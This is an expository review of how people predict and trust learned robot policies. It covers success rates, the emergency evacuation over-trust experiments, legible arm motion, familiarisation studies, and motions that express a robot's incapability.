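# Anticipating what a learned robot will do: transparency of robot policies to the people who use them

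## Why people need to predict what a learned robot will do

A robot's policy maps what it senses to what it does next. An engineer writes the policy of a conventional industrial robot by hand, and the people working nearby can learn it from a manual or a training day. A learned robot gets its policy from data or from trial and error, so nobody has a set of rules to give them. Transparency is how accurately end-users can anticipate such a robot's behaviour and failures. End-users here are people who work with, supervise, ride in or decide to deploy a robot they did not build.

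### Where a learned policy comes from

Suppose a robot arm puts cans of soup on a kitchen shelf. At each moment, its policy receives a description of the situation, called the state, which might be a camera image plus the angles of the arm's joints. The policy turns that state into a movement, such as two centimetres to the left with the gripper open. The movement changes the image, the policy produces another movement, and this repeats until the can is on the shelf, something goes wrong or time runs out. One such run is called a rollout.

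*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes two common ways to train a policy like this. In imitation learning, a person demonstrates the task, for instance by guiding the robot's arm by hand, and training adjusts the policy until it reproduces what the person did. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries different actions, and training adjusts the policy to earn a higher score from a reward function. A self-driving car's reward might rise as its travel time falls. That reward leaves out safety, and safe driving is hard to write as an equation, so some systems have a person watch and give the score instead, with 0 for a collision and 1 for a finished task.

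A user can't read a learned policy to find out what the robot will do. The cause of a scripted robot's decision is somewhere in its program, but Walker (2025), in *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent*, points out that the cause of a learned policy's decision may be a difference between lists of numbers that mean nothing to the user. Writing out what the robot does in every state works in a tightly structured factory, but Huang (2019), in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, argues that it is impossible for traffic or for the crowd in a hotel lobby. Seeing examples doesn't solve the problem either, because if the neural network is flexible enough, its action in one state shows only what it does in that state. The network does not guarantee similar movements in similar situations, although people reasonably assume that it will produce them.

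Many current policies also involve chance. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. In one common design, flow matching, the network starts from a list of random numbers and transforms it into the next short burst of movement. Different random numbers can give different movements for the same image and instruction. In an experiment in *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization* (2026), they led to both successes and failures in the same scene. Even slight early differences accumulate, because each burst of movement changes the next camera image. The robots in *SOLE-R1* (2026), by contrast, act deterministically during evaluation. Where a policy does sample its actions, the best possible prediction of a single run may be a probability.

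### What counts as transparency

A mental model is a person's working idea of what a robot is trying to do, what it can do and how it will act. A robot is transparent to someone when their mental model lets them correctly predict what it will do.

Predicting a robot's behavior is different from having it explained. If a robot drops a can and then gives a fluent explanation, the explanation helps the user only if it makes the next drop easier to predict. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) warn in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* that explanations from a language model can be convincing and still fail to reflect the robot's internal reasoning. They also distinguish "transparency-in-use", meaning that people can follow the robot's actions as they happen, from disclosure of how the system functions. A buyer could read a company's complete account of its training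 data and still not know which way the robot's arm is about to swing.

Researchers define transparency in different ways. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) collects definitions that equate it with predictability, with the robot's explanations of its actions, and with users' understanding of its abilities, intent and constraints. Walker's definition is broader: a system is transparent if it provides enough information about its internal state for people to accomplish their objectives. Angelopoulos and colleagues also built a questionnaire with the help of 1,223 participants. They expected four dimensions but found three in the answers: illegibility, explainability and predictability. The questionnaire is useful, but it measures *perceived* transparency. Someone can give a robot the highest rating for predictability and still be wrong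 about what it will do, so comparing people's predictions with the robot's behaviour is a stricter test.

### What people use the predictions for

Calibrated trust means relying on a robot where it is reliable and not where it is unreliable. Over-trust is relying on a robot in situations it cannot handle, and under-trust is avoiding a robot that would have done the job. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the harms are unequal. Over-trust can lead to a robot hitting someone who did not expect contact, while under-trust leaves a useful capability unused. Under-trust does perpetuate itself, though, because a person who expects little of a robot rarely tries it and so never learns what it can do. Trust should also depend on how reliable the robot is at the specific task. A user who trusts an arm equally whether it grasps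 60% or 90% of objects is not tracking reliability, and one who infers from good grasping that the arm will hand over a knife safely is applying trust from one task to another. More information does not always help, because it can leave people feeling that they understand a robot when they don't, and Angelopoulos and colleagues list over-trust among the possible side effects of transparency.

People who share a task with a robot need to predict its actions early. Pagliarani and colleagues give the example of an assistive arm that is carrying a cup and may be about to hand it over or set it down. If the person finds out only at the end of the movement, it is too late to reach out. A pause is just as ambiguous, since the robot might be yielding, replanning or failing. Roboticists call motion legible when people can infer its goal early.

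People need to find out what a robot has learned before they deploy it. Habibian and colleagues imagine a person who teaches an arm to insert one chair leg and then expects it to finish the chair. The teacher does not know whether the arm has learned to insert legs or will break them. Developers often check a policy by measuring how far its actions differ from the demonstrator's in held-out demonstrations, which are recordings not used in training. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) shows that this check can miss a common failure. Across four kinds of policy on a low-cost arm, the most common failure was that the arm never left its rest pose. This happened in 47% of rollouts for a VLA named SmolVLA, and in 96% for an imitation-learning method called Diffusion Policy when its training data still included the idle seconds before each demonstration. Held-out demonstrations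 cannot reveal this failure because the demonstrator always moved. SmolVLA and another VLA, π0.5, had almost the same held-out error (4.98 and 5.11), but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%. Nearly all of the difference came from arms that never started. Among rollouts that did start, held-out error was a decent guide to success, so the check is worth doing alongside others.

When a person supervises a robot, a wrong prediction can be fatal. Huang describes a safety driver, a person who sits in an autonomous car to take over if necessary. She may expect the car to handle a dangerous situation, and so fail to act when it doesn't. She may also panic and take control unnecessarily when the car does something safe that she did not expect. Faster reflexes would not prevent either mistake, because both come from wrong expectations about the car. Runtime monitors, programs that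 watch a policy and raise an alarm when failure looks likely, can do some of the watching, but a supervisor still needs some idea of what the machine will do next.

### Failure, danger and surprise

The needless takeover shows that a robot's action can be unexpected without being a failure or a danger. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a method for finding failures in robot policies, sorts unsuccessful pick-and-place attempts into missed grasps, lost grips, collisions and timeouts. It treats a collision as a safety violation with zero tolerance and a timeout only as degraded performance. An arm that runs out of time with the can still in its gripper has failed its task without hurting anyone, while one that strikes someone's elbow on the way to putting the can on the shelf has broken a safety limit even though it completed the task.

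A robot can surprise people even when it is safe and completes its task. A robot arm may take a strange, looping route to the shelf, touch nothing and put the can exactly where it belongs, but a bystander who jumps back from it has still had a bad interaction and might knock something over. A robot can also be predictable without being safe, for example if it bangs into the same cupboard door every time. Transparency therefore cannot replace safety, but it does help people avoid dangers that engineers have not yet removed.

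### What a success rate leaves out

Developers usually publish a success rate, the share of rollouts in which the robot completed its task. This rate depends partly on how success is counted and partly on chance. In *SOLE-R1*, the evaluators typically run 20 rollouts in simulation or 10 on a real robot, and a rollout succeeds if the robot meets the goal at any moment before time runs out. An arm that shelves a can and then sweeps it onto the floor would therefore count as successful. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) repeated an identical test of one VLA ten times and got widely varying success rates. Running more trials did not fully remove the variation.

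Even an accurate success rate is an average, and the failures may all occur in one kind of situation. *WasserMan* (2026), a benchmark for underwater robots, includes a task in which the robot opens a hatch. When the evaluators shifted the hatch sideways, the learned policies lost all their successes, while a reference controller kept all of its own in the same scenes, which shows that the task was still possible. An average over the old and new positions would not describe how the policies perform at either one. In *Distracted Robot* (2025), a study of cluttered scenes, policies with similar average success rates succeeded in partly different scenes and failed in different ways.

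Success rate is the most popular measure in the field, but ordinary people did not predict outcomes very well from it in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 112 people online and kept data from 101. Each participant considered 16 real robot tasks, with different combinations of success rates and descriptions of failures, and then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing. The researchers picked the outcome at random in proportion to the robot's true success rate. Higher rates made people more confident, but participants who saw an estimated success rate for the task predicted the outcome correctly only 61.9% of the time. The average success rate across the tasks was about 66%, so someone who had predicted success every time would have done slightly better. This comparison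 is rough, because the researchers inferred predictions from confidence ratings and counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure.

Descriptions of failures did not significantly improve these yes-or-no predictions, but most participants rated the descriptions useful. That makes sense, because people can use a description to prepare for a failure. Sheidlower and colleagues give the example of a robot putting away a vase. A user who knows that the robot sometimes drops the vase can stand close and be ready to catch it. Knowing only that the robot succeeds 80% of the time would not help the user prepare in this way. Success rates are still useful for comparing policies. *RoboEval* (2025), a benchmark whose main argument is that success alone is an incomplete measure, found that the success rate was the best single measure for telling policies apart.

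### Learning by watching, and choosing what to watch

Without better information, people learn about a robot by being around it. Huang calls this passive familiarisation and criticises it as slow and risky. What people learn depends on which situations happen to come up, so a passenger may need hours or days to get a feel for how an autonomous car drives, and during that time they are riding in a machine they misunderstand. Pagliarani and colleagues observe that drivers of partly automated cars now discover the car's limits by watching it fail during the first few drives.

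Human intuition is a poor substitute for experience with a learned robot. A person who reached for a bowl and missed would notice, but *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) describes a robot that missed the bowl and still carried its empty gripper towards the plate. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), a set of simple-seeming manipulation tasks, no general-purpose policy succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task, and success fell to 0% when the target object was inside a container. Experience also goes out of date. The manufacturer may update the policy while the user's mental model stays the same, or the hardware may wear out while months of uneventful use make the user more confident.

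Huang's alternative is to choose which behaviour people see, and she treats this choice as an optimisation problem. Let $\theta^*$ stand for the robot's true parameters, such as the weights in its reward function, and let $b(\theta)$ be the probability that a person assigns to each candidate $\theta$. Transparency is complete when all of the probability sits on $\theta^*$. After the person sees the robot do $\xi$ in situation $s$, the model assumes a Bayesian update:

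$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,P_H(\xi \mid \theta, s)$$

Here $P_H$ is how likely the person thinks that behaviour would be if $\theta$ were true. The value of the example is the improvement $\log b'(\theta^*) - \log b(\theta^*)$. Over a series of examples the intermediate terms cancel, so the best series is the one that leaves the person with the highest final belief in $\theta^*$.

Huang illustrates this with a robot on a small grid. The robot earns 10 points for reaching a dark blue square and 1 for a light blue square, and loses 10 for entering a grey one. The observer does not know which blue square is worth more or whether entering a grey square loses points. If the robot starts beside the dark blue square, it steps onto that square, and the observer learns nothing about grey squares. If the robot starts beside the light blue square, it ignores that square and goes all the way around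 the grey ones to reach the dark blue one, which shows the observer that dark blue is worth more and that entering grey squares loses points.

The weak point is $P_H$, because the whole calculation depends on this guess about how people draw conclusions. Huang concedes that real observers reason noisily and cannot see every detail of a movement. Neural networks impose a stricter limit, because each example reveals the policy's action in only one state and no short series of examples can determine $\theta^*$. She gets around this by showing people only critical states, the relatively few in which the choice of action makes a large difference to the outcome.

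## Trust: the evacuation robot people followed after it had erred

Experiments have not consistently shown that people expect less of a robot after seeing it make a mistake, though they should. In the best-known experiment, people followed a robot through what looked like a fire, minutes after watching it get lost. In online simulations of almost the same events, most people stopped following the robot.

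### The fire experiment

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had each participant watch a robot do an ordinary task and then give directions in an emergency. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them the study's true purpose. A brightly coloured robot with the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side led each volunteer to a conference room, while a hidden researcher steered it. The robot took some volunteers straight there, but with others it first went into the wrong room and drove around in a circle twice.

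While the volunteers completed a survey and read an article with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit, with white arms that pointed towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked a different route, back to the doorway they had entered through.

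The main comparison had 26 participants, half of whom had seen the robot get lost. All 26 followed it. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) reports that most participants said they had noticed the mistake. But 13 people is a small group. If one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, a group of 13 would still contain no refusers about 5% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with the mistake putting off a few people, but not most of them.

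The other 16 volunteers took part in smaller follow-up conditions with worse robots. In one, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told the volunteer that it had broken down. In another, the robot pointed during the emergency to a dark room with no visible exit. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, 2 waited beside it for further instructions and 3 left through the marked exit. Since everyone in the main comparison followed, 11 of the 16 people in the follow-ups must have done so too. (Wagner and colleagues later counted one more person as following or standing by the robot.)

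In the dark-room condition, most people did not leave the way they had come in. This is less alarming than if most had walked into the dark room, because some volunteers in the follow-ups only stood and waited. It is still the strongest evidence of over-trust in the experiment, since these people could see that the robot's directions were bad, whereas in the main comparison the robot pointed to a real exit. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers as saying that errors during the emergency itself were the only thing they found that stopped people from following the robot.

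### Why people followed it

Wagner and colleagues had a theory of trust that predicted the opposite result. They define trust as a belief that someone or something will act to reduce your risk when you have put yourself at risk. For a person deciding whether to follow a guide, the risk is

$$R = L \times p$$

Here $L$ is how much worse off the person will be if the guide fails than if it succeeds, and $p$ is the probability they assign to failure. They should follow if $R$ is below the risk they are willing to accept. Watching the robot get lost should raise $p$, and a fire should make $L$ very large, so the researchers expected people to refuse to follow.

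The participants' accounts suggest some ways this could have gone wrong. Several explained the danger away as part of the experiment. Others said that they saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. For these people $L$ may have been close to zero. Wagner and colleagues also suggest that $p$ may not have risen, because people may not have treated the robot's wandering as a guide to how it would behave in an emergency. That could be sensible, since a machine built for evacuations might be good at finding exits even if it is bad at finding conference rooms.

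Many participants may not have weighed up the risk. Many said in the survey that they had not noticed the exit sign and had focused almost entirely on the robot. If they did not realise that they had an alternative, they were not choosing to trust the robot over it. The researchers also suggested that the students may have come to see the robot as an authority figure, followed it out of politeness, or thought that they had to follow it to finish the study.

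When asked whether they trusted the robot, 81% of participants said that following it meant they did. Wagner and colleagues suspect that people inferred this afterwards from their own behaviour. They also describe an experiment in which a robot asked people to let it into a locked dormitory. Of the fifteen people who identified it as a possible bomb threat, thirteen still let it in. So people can go along with a robot without expecting it to behave well. The fire experiment recorded whether people followed the robot, not what they predicted it would do, so it is only indirect evidence about their mental models.

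### Why people abandoned the robot in simulations

The same group had already run a very similar scenario online. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), participants moved through a virtual office, followed a robot to a meeting room and then read that a fire alarm had gone off. They had 30 seconds to get out. When the robot had taken a direct route to the meeting room, 71% of 56 people followed it in the emergency. When it had taken a detour through another room, 24% of 58 did. Most participants in this study who did not follow a robot went to a nearby marked exit.

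Chance does not explain the gap between this study and the fire experiment, even with so few participants. If people in the real building had followed the lost robot at the online rate of 24%, the probability of all 13 following would have been less than one in 100 million.

Two further online experiments, with 106 and 129 people, show that reliance depends on what people think they stand to lose. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked people to escape from two virtual mazes and let them decide before each one whether to use a robot guide. In one experiment, the researchers told participants they would survive only if they got out in time. About half of the people the robot had guided badly in the first maze refused it in the second, compared with one in 30 of those it had guided well. In the other experiment,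 participants stood to lose a $1 bonus. Self-reported trust fell by 53% after a failure in both experiments, but when only money was at stake, 70% of the people who had seen the robot fail used it again. Some thought it was better than no help, some expected it to improve, and some were just curious.

People also have to recognise a failure before it can change their minds. While piloting the mazes, the researchers tried two robot designs that they later dropped. One robot nearly reached the exit and then kept driving into a wall, but participants did not understand that it was hitting the wall, so they did not realise that it had failed. The other searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes.

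The kind of mistake can't fully explain the difference between the real building and the virtual one, because in both the robot took a roundabout route to a meeting room. Physical presence may matter. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when the robot gave the instruction over a video link. The participants also differed. In the real building, on a university's premises, they were mostly students, and in the virtual one they were paid online workers.

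The simulation also made the alternative much more obvious. Participants were told that they could choose any path out, and an exit sign was plainly visible on the screen. In the real building, nobody pointed out the other route, and many people overlooked the sign. Participants in the simulation were also told that they would not survive unless they got out quickly. Real smoke in a university building seems to have been less convincing as a sign of danger, at least to some volunteers. Survey answers give these last two explanations some support, but the studies differed in all of these ways at once, so it is impossible to tell from them which difference mattered most.

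### Explanations that raise trust too far

Robinette and colleagues used the virtual office to test whether messages in a speech bubble above a robot would get people to follow it after it had made a mistake. An apology or a promise to do better had no significant effect if it appeared right after the detour. When the same messages appeared during the emergency, people followed the robot about as often as if it had never erred. The message "This exit is closer" also worked during the emergency, although the robot's exit was about as far away as the marked one and the robot was no better at guiding people than before. The message made people rely on the robot more without giving them any true information about it.

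A genuine explanation can have the same effect. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students at Cameron University judged whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. Across three studies, the students at first considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted.

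Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2016) read this result more favourably in *Why is my robot behaving like that?*, citing it as evidence that feedback about failures helped people learn when they could rely on the system. This seems too generous, because the same explanation can correct under-trust in a good aid and create over-trust in a bad one. To calibrate trust, an explanation has to help people tell the aid's likely errors from its likely successes. For example, telling users that an aid tends to mistake tree shadows for soldiers is useful if they then check the slides with shadows more carefully, but not if they merely conclude that the errors have an innocent cause.

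### A live display of the robot's decisions

Theodorou and colleagues argue that a robot should report its goals, behaviour, senses and reliability all the time, not only after something has gone wrong. They tested part of this idea in *Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017), using a small tracked robot called R5 that roams around looking for people. Its designers wrote a plan with six "drives", such as avoiding obstacles, detecting a human and sleeping to save its battery. Each drive has a priority and a condition that triggers it, and an urgent drive can interrupt a less urgent one. A program called ABOD3 displayed the plan as a diagram and highlighted each part as the robot carried it out.

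In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot, and about half of them saw the diagram alongside it. In the second, 55 adults at a science centre in Bristol watched the real robot in a pen, with the display on for some periods and off for others. Afterwards participants described in their own words what the robot was doing and why. One researcher, who did not know which group each person was in, scored the answers for accuracy.

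| | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy out of 6, video | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| Accuracy out of 6, in person | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Thought the robot was "thinking", video | 36% | 65% |
| Thought the robot was "thinking", in person | 46% | 56% |

The improvement in accuracy was large and statistically significant in both experiments. In the video experiment, more of the people who saw the display said that the robot was thinking, though they did not rate it as more intelligent. This surprised the researchers, who had expected that seeing the machinery would make people less inclined to describe the robot in human terms. Wortham and colleagues suggest that people believe moving around a room is easy and were surprised by how many steps it involves. The result on thinking is fragile, because the difference on video was right at the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.050) and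 the smaller difference in person was not significant.

Even with the display, the average participant earned little more than half the available points. Some people with science or engineering degrees invented elaborate purposes for the robot. One wondered whether it was mapping the area so it could throw something into a bucket.

The accuracy scores probably overstate how much the display would help someone working near R5. The labels on the diagram were legible and named the drives, so they nearly gave away the answers to questions about what the robot was doing. In Bristol, people could also keep watching while filling in the questionnaire. The researchers did not ask anyone to predict R5's next move.

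### Applying the results to learned policies

None of these systems ran a learned policy. A person steered the robot in the fire experiment, the virtual robots followed fixed waypoints, and R5 carried out a plan its designers had written. The findings about people may still apply to learned robots, because a volunteer in a smoky hallway cannot tell whether a neural network or a hidden researcher is moving the robot. The case for a live display is weaker, because ABOD3 relied on R5's named priorities and a neural network has no such list. Somebody would have to build a second system to label what the network is doing, and the labels might be wrong.

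A learned robot's mistakes are also harder to interpret. If a hand-written navigation program gets lost on the way to a meeting room, people can reasonably suspect that it will get lost on the way to an exit. A learned policy may fail in one corridor and do well in the next, or even succeed on a second try in the same one. People can therefore misjudge it either by abandoning it after any error or by ignoring the error.

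The fire experiment cannot show how far people's trust was from the right level, because the guide robot had no reliability of its own at finding exits. A researcher decided where it would point. To measure calibration, an experimenter would need a robot with a known success rate that varied by situation, and would then check whether people followed it more often when it was usually right.

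## Collaboration: robot arm motion that partners can anticipate

Someone who shares a table with a robot arm has to guess every few seconds what it is doing, mostly from the way it moves. Engineers can make those guesses easier by choosing the arm's movements with the observer in mind. This works well in experiments where a planner with a known objective moves the arm, but it is much harder with a learned policy.

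### Predictable and legible motion

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two ways a robot's motion can be easy to anticipate. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

Suppose two cups stand side by side and the arm reaches for the one on the right. An onlooker who knows this expects the hand to go straight there. But for the first half of a straight reach, the hand is heading roughly towards both cups, so an onlooker who doesn't know the goal learns little from the motion. Swinging the hand out to the right first reveals the goal early, but nobody would expect that path.

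The mathematics assumes that people expect robots to be efficient. Let $C[\xi]$ be the cost of a path $\xi$, which is low for short, smooth movements. The most predictable path from the start $S$ to the goal $G^*$ is then the cheapest one:

$$\xi_{\text{predictable}} = \arg\min_{\xi:\,S \to G^*} C[\xi]$$

For legibility, imagine an observer who has watched the arm move from $S$ to some point $Q$. The model gives each possible goal $G$ the probability

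$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) \propto P(G)\,\frac{\exp\left(-C[\xi_{S \to Q}] - V_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-V_G(S)\right)}$$

where $P(G)$ is how likely the goal seemed beforehand and $V_G(Q)$ is the cost of the cheapest path from $Q$ to $G$. The top of the fraction depends on the cost of reaching $G$ by way of $Q$, and the bottom on the cost of going there directly. A goal therefore becomes less likely the more wasteful the arm's route would be if that were the goal. The most legible path keeps the probability of the true goal as high as possible throughout the movement:

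$$\xi_{\text{legible}} = \arg\max_{\xi:\,S \to G^*} \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \xi_{S \to \xi(t)})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int f(t)\,dt}$$

The weight $f(t)$ is larger near the beginning, because any path reveals its goal by the end.

Suppose goals A and B are equally likely, and the minimum cost of reaching either from the start is 10. The arm has followed a path with a cost of 4, and the remaining cost would be 7 to A or 9 to B. The total would be 11 for A, which is 1 above the minimum, and 13 for B, which is 3 above it. The odds in favour of A are $e^{-1}$ to $e^{-3}$, or $e^2$ to 1, so the probability of A is about 88%.

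The arm could have reached A with less effort. Suppose that on the path of least effort, after the same 4 units, the arm still needs 6 to reach A and 6.5 to reach B. The odds are then only $e^{0.5}$ to 1 in favor of A, or about 62%. The arm has to use 1 extra unit of effort to raise the observer's confidence from 62% to 88%, so no single path is both the most predictable and the most legible. This conflict mostly disappears when the goals are far apart, because even the direct path soon rules out the wrong goal.

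The cost of 4 appears in the scores of both goals and cancels out, so the imagined observer's guess depends only on where the arm is now, not on how it got there. The observer also considers only the goals on the list, whereas a real person who sees the arm swing far to the right may wonder whether it is reaching for a cup at all. This seems to happen in practice. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) found that exaggeration made motion more legible only up to a point, beyond which people became confused and less confident that they knew the goal. The paper's planner therefore limits how surprising a path can be.

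### Filling tea orders with a robot

Two years later, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) tested the distinction on people working with a real arm. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, 18 people filled pretend tea orders with a robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup while the participant collected the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins. The participant did not know in advance which cup the robot would choose for the first and third orders. The third order was the main test because the two possible cups stood close together and far from the robot.

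Each participant did the task with predictable motion, legible motion and functional motion, which only has to reach the goal without collisions. The functional planner connects randomly chosen arm positions until it finds a clear route, so the arm can twist about or seem to head for the wrong cup. The researchers generated a few functional paths for each reach and used the least legible one. The functional results therefore show how badly such a planner can perform rather than how it usually performs. Every type of motion took the same time, so speed can't explain the differences.

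The main measure was coordination time, which ran from the start of the robot's movement until the participant named the right cup or reached for the right ingredients. Legible motion cut it by 33% compared with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were quicker with it. Coordination took much longer with functional motion than with either of the others. On the first order, where the cups were far apart, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion, which is consistent with the model.

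Participants did not use all of this head start to work faster. Some inferred the right cup early but then hesitated and looked back at the robot to make sure. Fifteen of the 18 finished the third order sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, but the average difference in time was not statistically significant. One person did very well even with functional motion because he had noticed that the robot fetched the cups in the same order each time.

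Twelve participants preferred legible motion overall. They rated functional motion worst for fluency, trust, comfort and everything else the researchers asked about. The differences between predictable and legible motion on these scales were not significant. Few people seemed afraid of the functional motion. Some leaned away from the arm, but most kept working beside it and complained that they couldn't tell which cup it was going for. One, hurrying to catch up, called out "Wait for me!" Several read intentions into the random paths, saying that the robot was searching or had tricked them, and a couple rated the functional program the most intelligent.

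Surprisingly, participants tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable than the predictable motion, and some described the direct path as inefficient. The researchers suspected that people were rationalising, concluding that they had expected the legible motion because it had been easy to work with. In an online follow-up, 16 people first imagined how the arm would move and then watched videos of both motions. With no task to coordinate, they chose the predictable motion as the better match about 70% of the time. When people work with a robot and then fill in a questionnaire like the one Angelopoulos and colleagues built, their answers may therefore reflect how smoothly the work went.

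The study was small, and its design favored legible motion. Only the participant had to respond to the other's movements, and the two cups were close together, which is when a direct reach is most ambiguous. Dragan and colleagues suggest predictable motion for people who work close to a robot but don't need to infer its goal, and think functional motion may be enough on a factory floor where everyone's role is fixed.

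### How far practice gets people

An engineer could also leave the motion unchanged and let people get used to it. *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) tested how well this works. The researchers recruited 25 people online and showed each 13 videos of HERB, a two-armed robot, reaching for a bottle at different places on a table. They told people to try to learn how the robot moves, which probably made the training more effective than casual watching. Before and after the videos, participants described how they expected HERB to reach in a given situation. They then saw three clearly different movements and picked the one that matched their expectation, or "none". Choosing at random among the three movements would give 33% accuracy.

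Accuracy rose from 62% to 77%. It was highest, at 84%, for situations shown in the training videos. Training did not help with bottle positions at the edge of the range, which the videos had left out. Participants were still confident that they could predict HERB's movements, rating themselves 5.76 out of 7 on average, and they believed the videos had helped them with new situations.

A second group of 24 people watched HERB reach in a less natural way. The researchers had changed the cost function so that the robot moved its shoulder more and its wrist less, contrary to how people reach. Training raised accuracy only from 34% to 48%. When the more natural movement was among the options, people still chose it 48% of the time after training, and chose the movement the robot would really make 43% of the time. The videos changed people's expectations, but not enough to overcome their assumptions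 about how an arm should move.

The researchers also repeated the experiment with 21 and 29 videos, and people did no better than with 13. With 29 they did somewhat worse, though this drop may be due to chance. *Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory*, a 2023 workshop paper, offers a possible explanation. It draws on a theory of classroom learning in which repetition is only the first step, and learners then need contrasting examples that fall outside the concept. On this view, more videos didn't help because they showed only movements HERB would make and none that it wouldn't. This is plausible, but the plateau alone doesn't confirm it, since people may simply find it hard to form a general picture of how an arm with seven joints moves.

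Familiarity also changes how people behave around a robot, sometimes in unsafe ways. In another experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa asked 16 people to stand as close to HERB as they could while feeling confident that its arm would not hit them. After watching the videos, they stood about 7 inches closer than before. Their average distance was close to the true safe distance, but half of them stood too close, including 5 of the 8 who had watched the more natural motion. People should leave a margin when a mistake means being hit by a robot arm, and familiarity seems to have led many of them not to.

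### Showing why a task is impossible

Partners also need to know when a robot can't do its part. If it simply stops, they have to guess why. The robot can repeat the failed action, but reaching for a cup again and again doesn't make it obvious that the cup is too heavy.

In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) generate a movement that shows what the robot is trying to do and what is stopping it. The robot keeps its hand where it got stuck and moves the rest of its body as the hand would have moved. If a cup is too heavy to lift, the elbow rises while the hand stays on the cup. If a shelf won't move, the body leans towards it. The robot then reverses the movement and repeats it.

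An optimiser finds the movement. Let $x_f$ be the place where the hand got stuck and $x_d$ the place where it should have ended up. The optimiser looks for a sequence of arm positions $\xi_0, \ldots, \xi_T$ that solves

$$\min_{\xi}\; c(\xi) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{t}\|\xi_{t+1} - \xi_t\|^2 \quad \text{with the hand fixed at } x_f$$

The sum penalises jerky movement, and the robot must also avoid collisions. The cost $c$ measures how badly the movement imitates the one the robot could not make. The version that worked best is

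$$c(\xi) = -\sum_b \|v_b\|\,\|w\|\,(\cos\theta_b)^k$$

where $w = x_d - x_f$ is the movement the hand should have made, $v_b$ is how far and in what direction body point $b$ (the elbow, shoulder or base) moves, and $\theta_b$ is the angle between the two. The cost falls as the body moves further in the right direction. The exponent $k$ controls how much direction matters. With $k = 1$, an elbow that moves at 60 degrees to the right direction earns half as much as one that moves the same distance straight along it. With $k = 3$, the value in the final version, it earns only an eighth. Using $k = 1$ made the elbow twist inwards in an exaggerated way when the robot was supposed to be lifting.

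More obvious approaches failed. When the optimiser copied the joint-angle changes that a successful lift would have involved, the elbow went down. When it copied how the elbow and shoulder would have moved in a successful push, the robot swung to the left, so the elbow's motion during a successful push is apparently a poor clue to what the robot is pushing.

Kwon and colleagues generated these movements for five tasks: lifting a cup that was too heavy, pushing an immovable shelf forwards and sideways, opening a locked cabinet and turning a locked door handle. People who watched videos of a simulated robot understood what it was trying to do and why it couldn't significantly better when it made these movements than when it repeated its failure. They also thought better of the robot and were more willing to work with it. The researchers hope this understanding will carry over to other tasks,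 so that someone who sees the robot fail to lift one cup will know not to hand it a heavier one.

The method applies only to tasks in which the hand gets stuck, and it requires the robot to recognise that it is stuck, which a learned policy often fails to do. Even with this method, the robot in *LIBERO-RECOVER* that missed a bowl and carried its empty gripper to the plate would not have shown anyone what went wrong.

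### When the motion comes from a learned policy

Planners that produce legible motion optimise an objective that an engineer wrote down, whereas a policy learned by imitation has no stated cost function. Researchers can try to infer a reward function from the policy's behaviour, but it may not behave consistently enough to fit one.

The theory is still useful, because the cost in the legibility formula is the one the *observer* expects the robot to minimise. An engineer could assume that people expect short, smooth movements and use the formula to score how legible a learned arm's movements are. Making those movements more legible is harder. A planner can work out a whole path in advance and bend it to reveal the goal, but a VLA generates only its next short burst of movement. If an outside program pushed the arm off course to make its goal clearer, the policy might end up in a situation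 unlike its training data and fail. It may be easier to have demonstrators exaggerate their movements, since imitation learning would copy the exaggeration.

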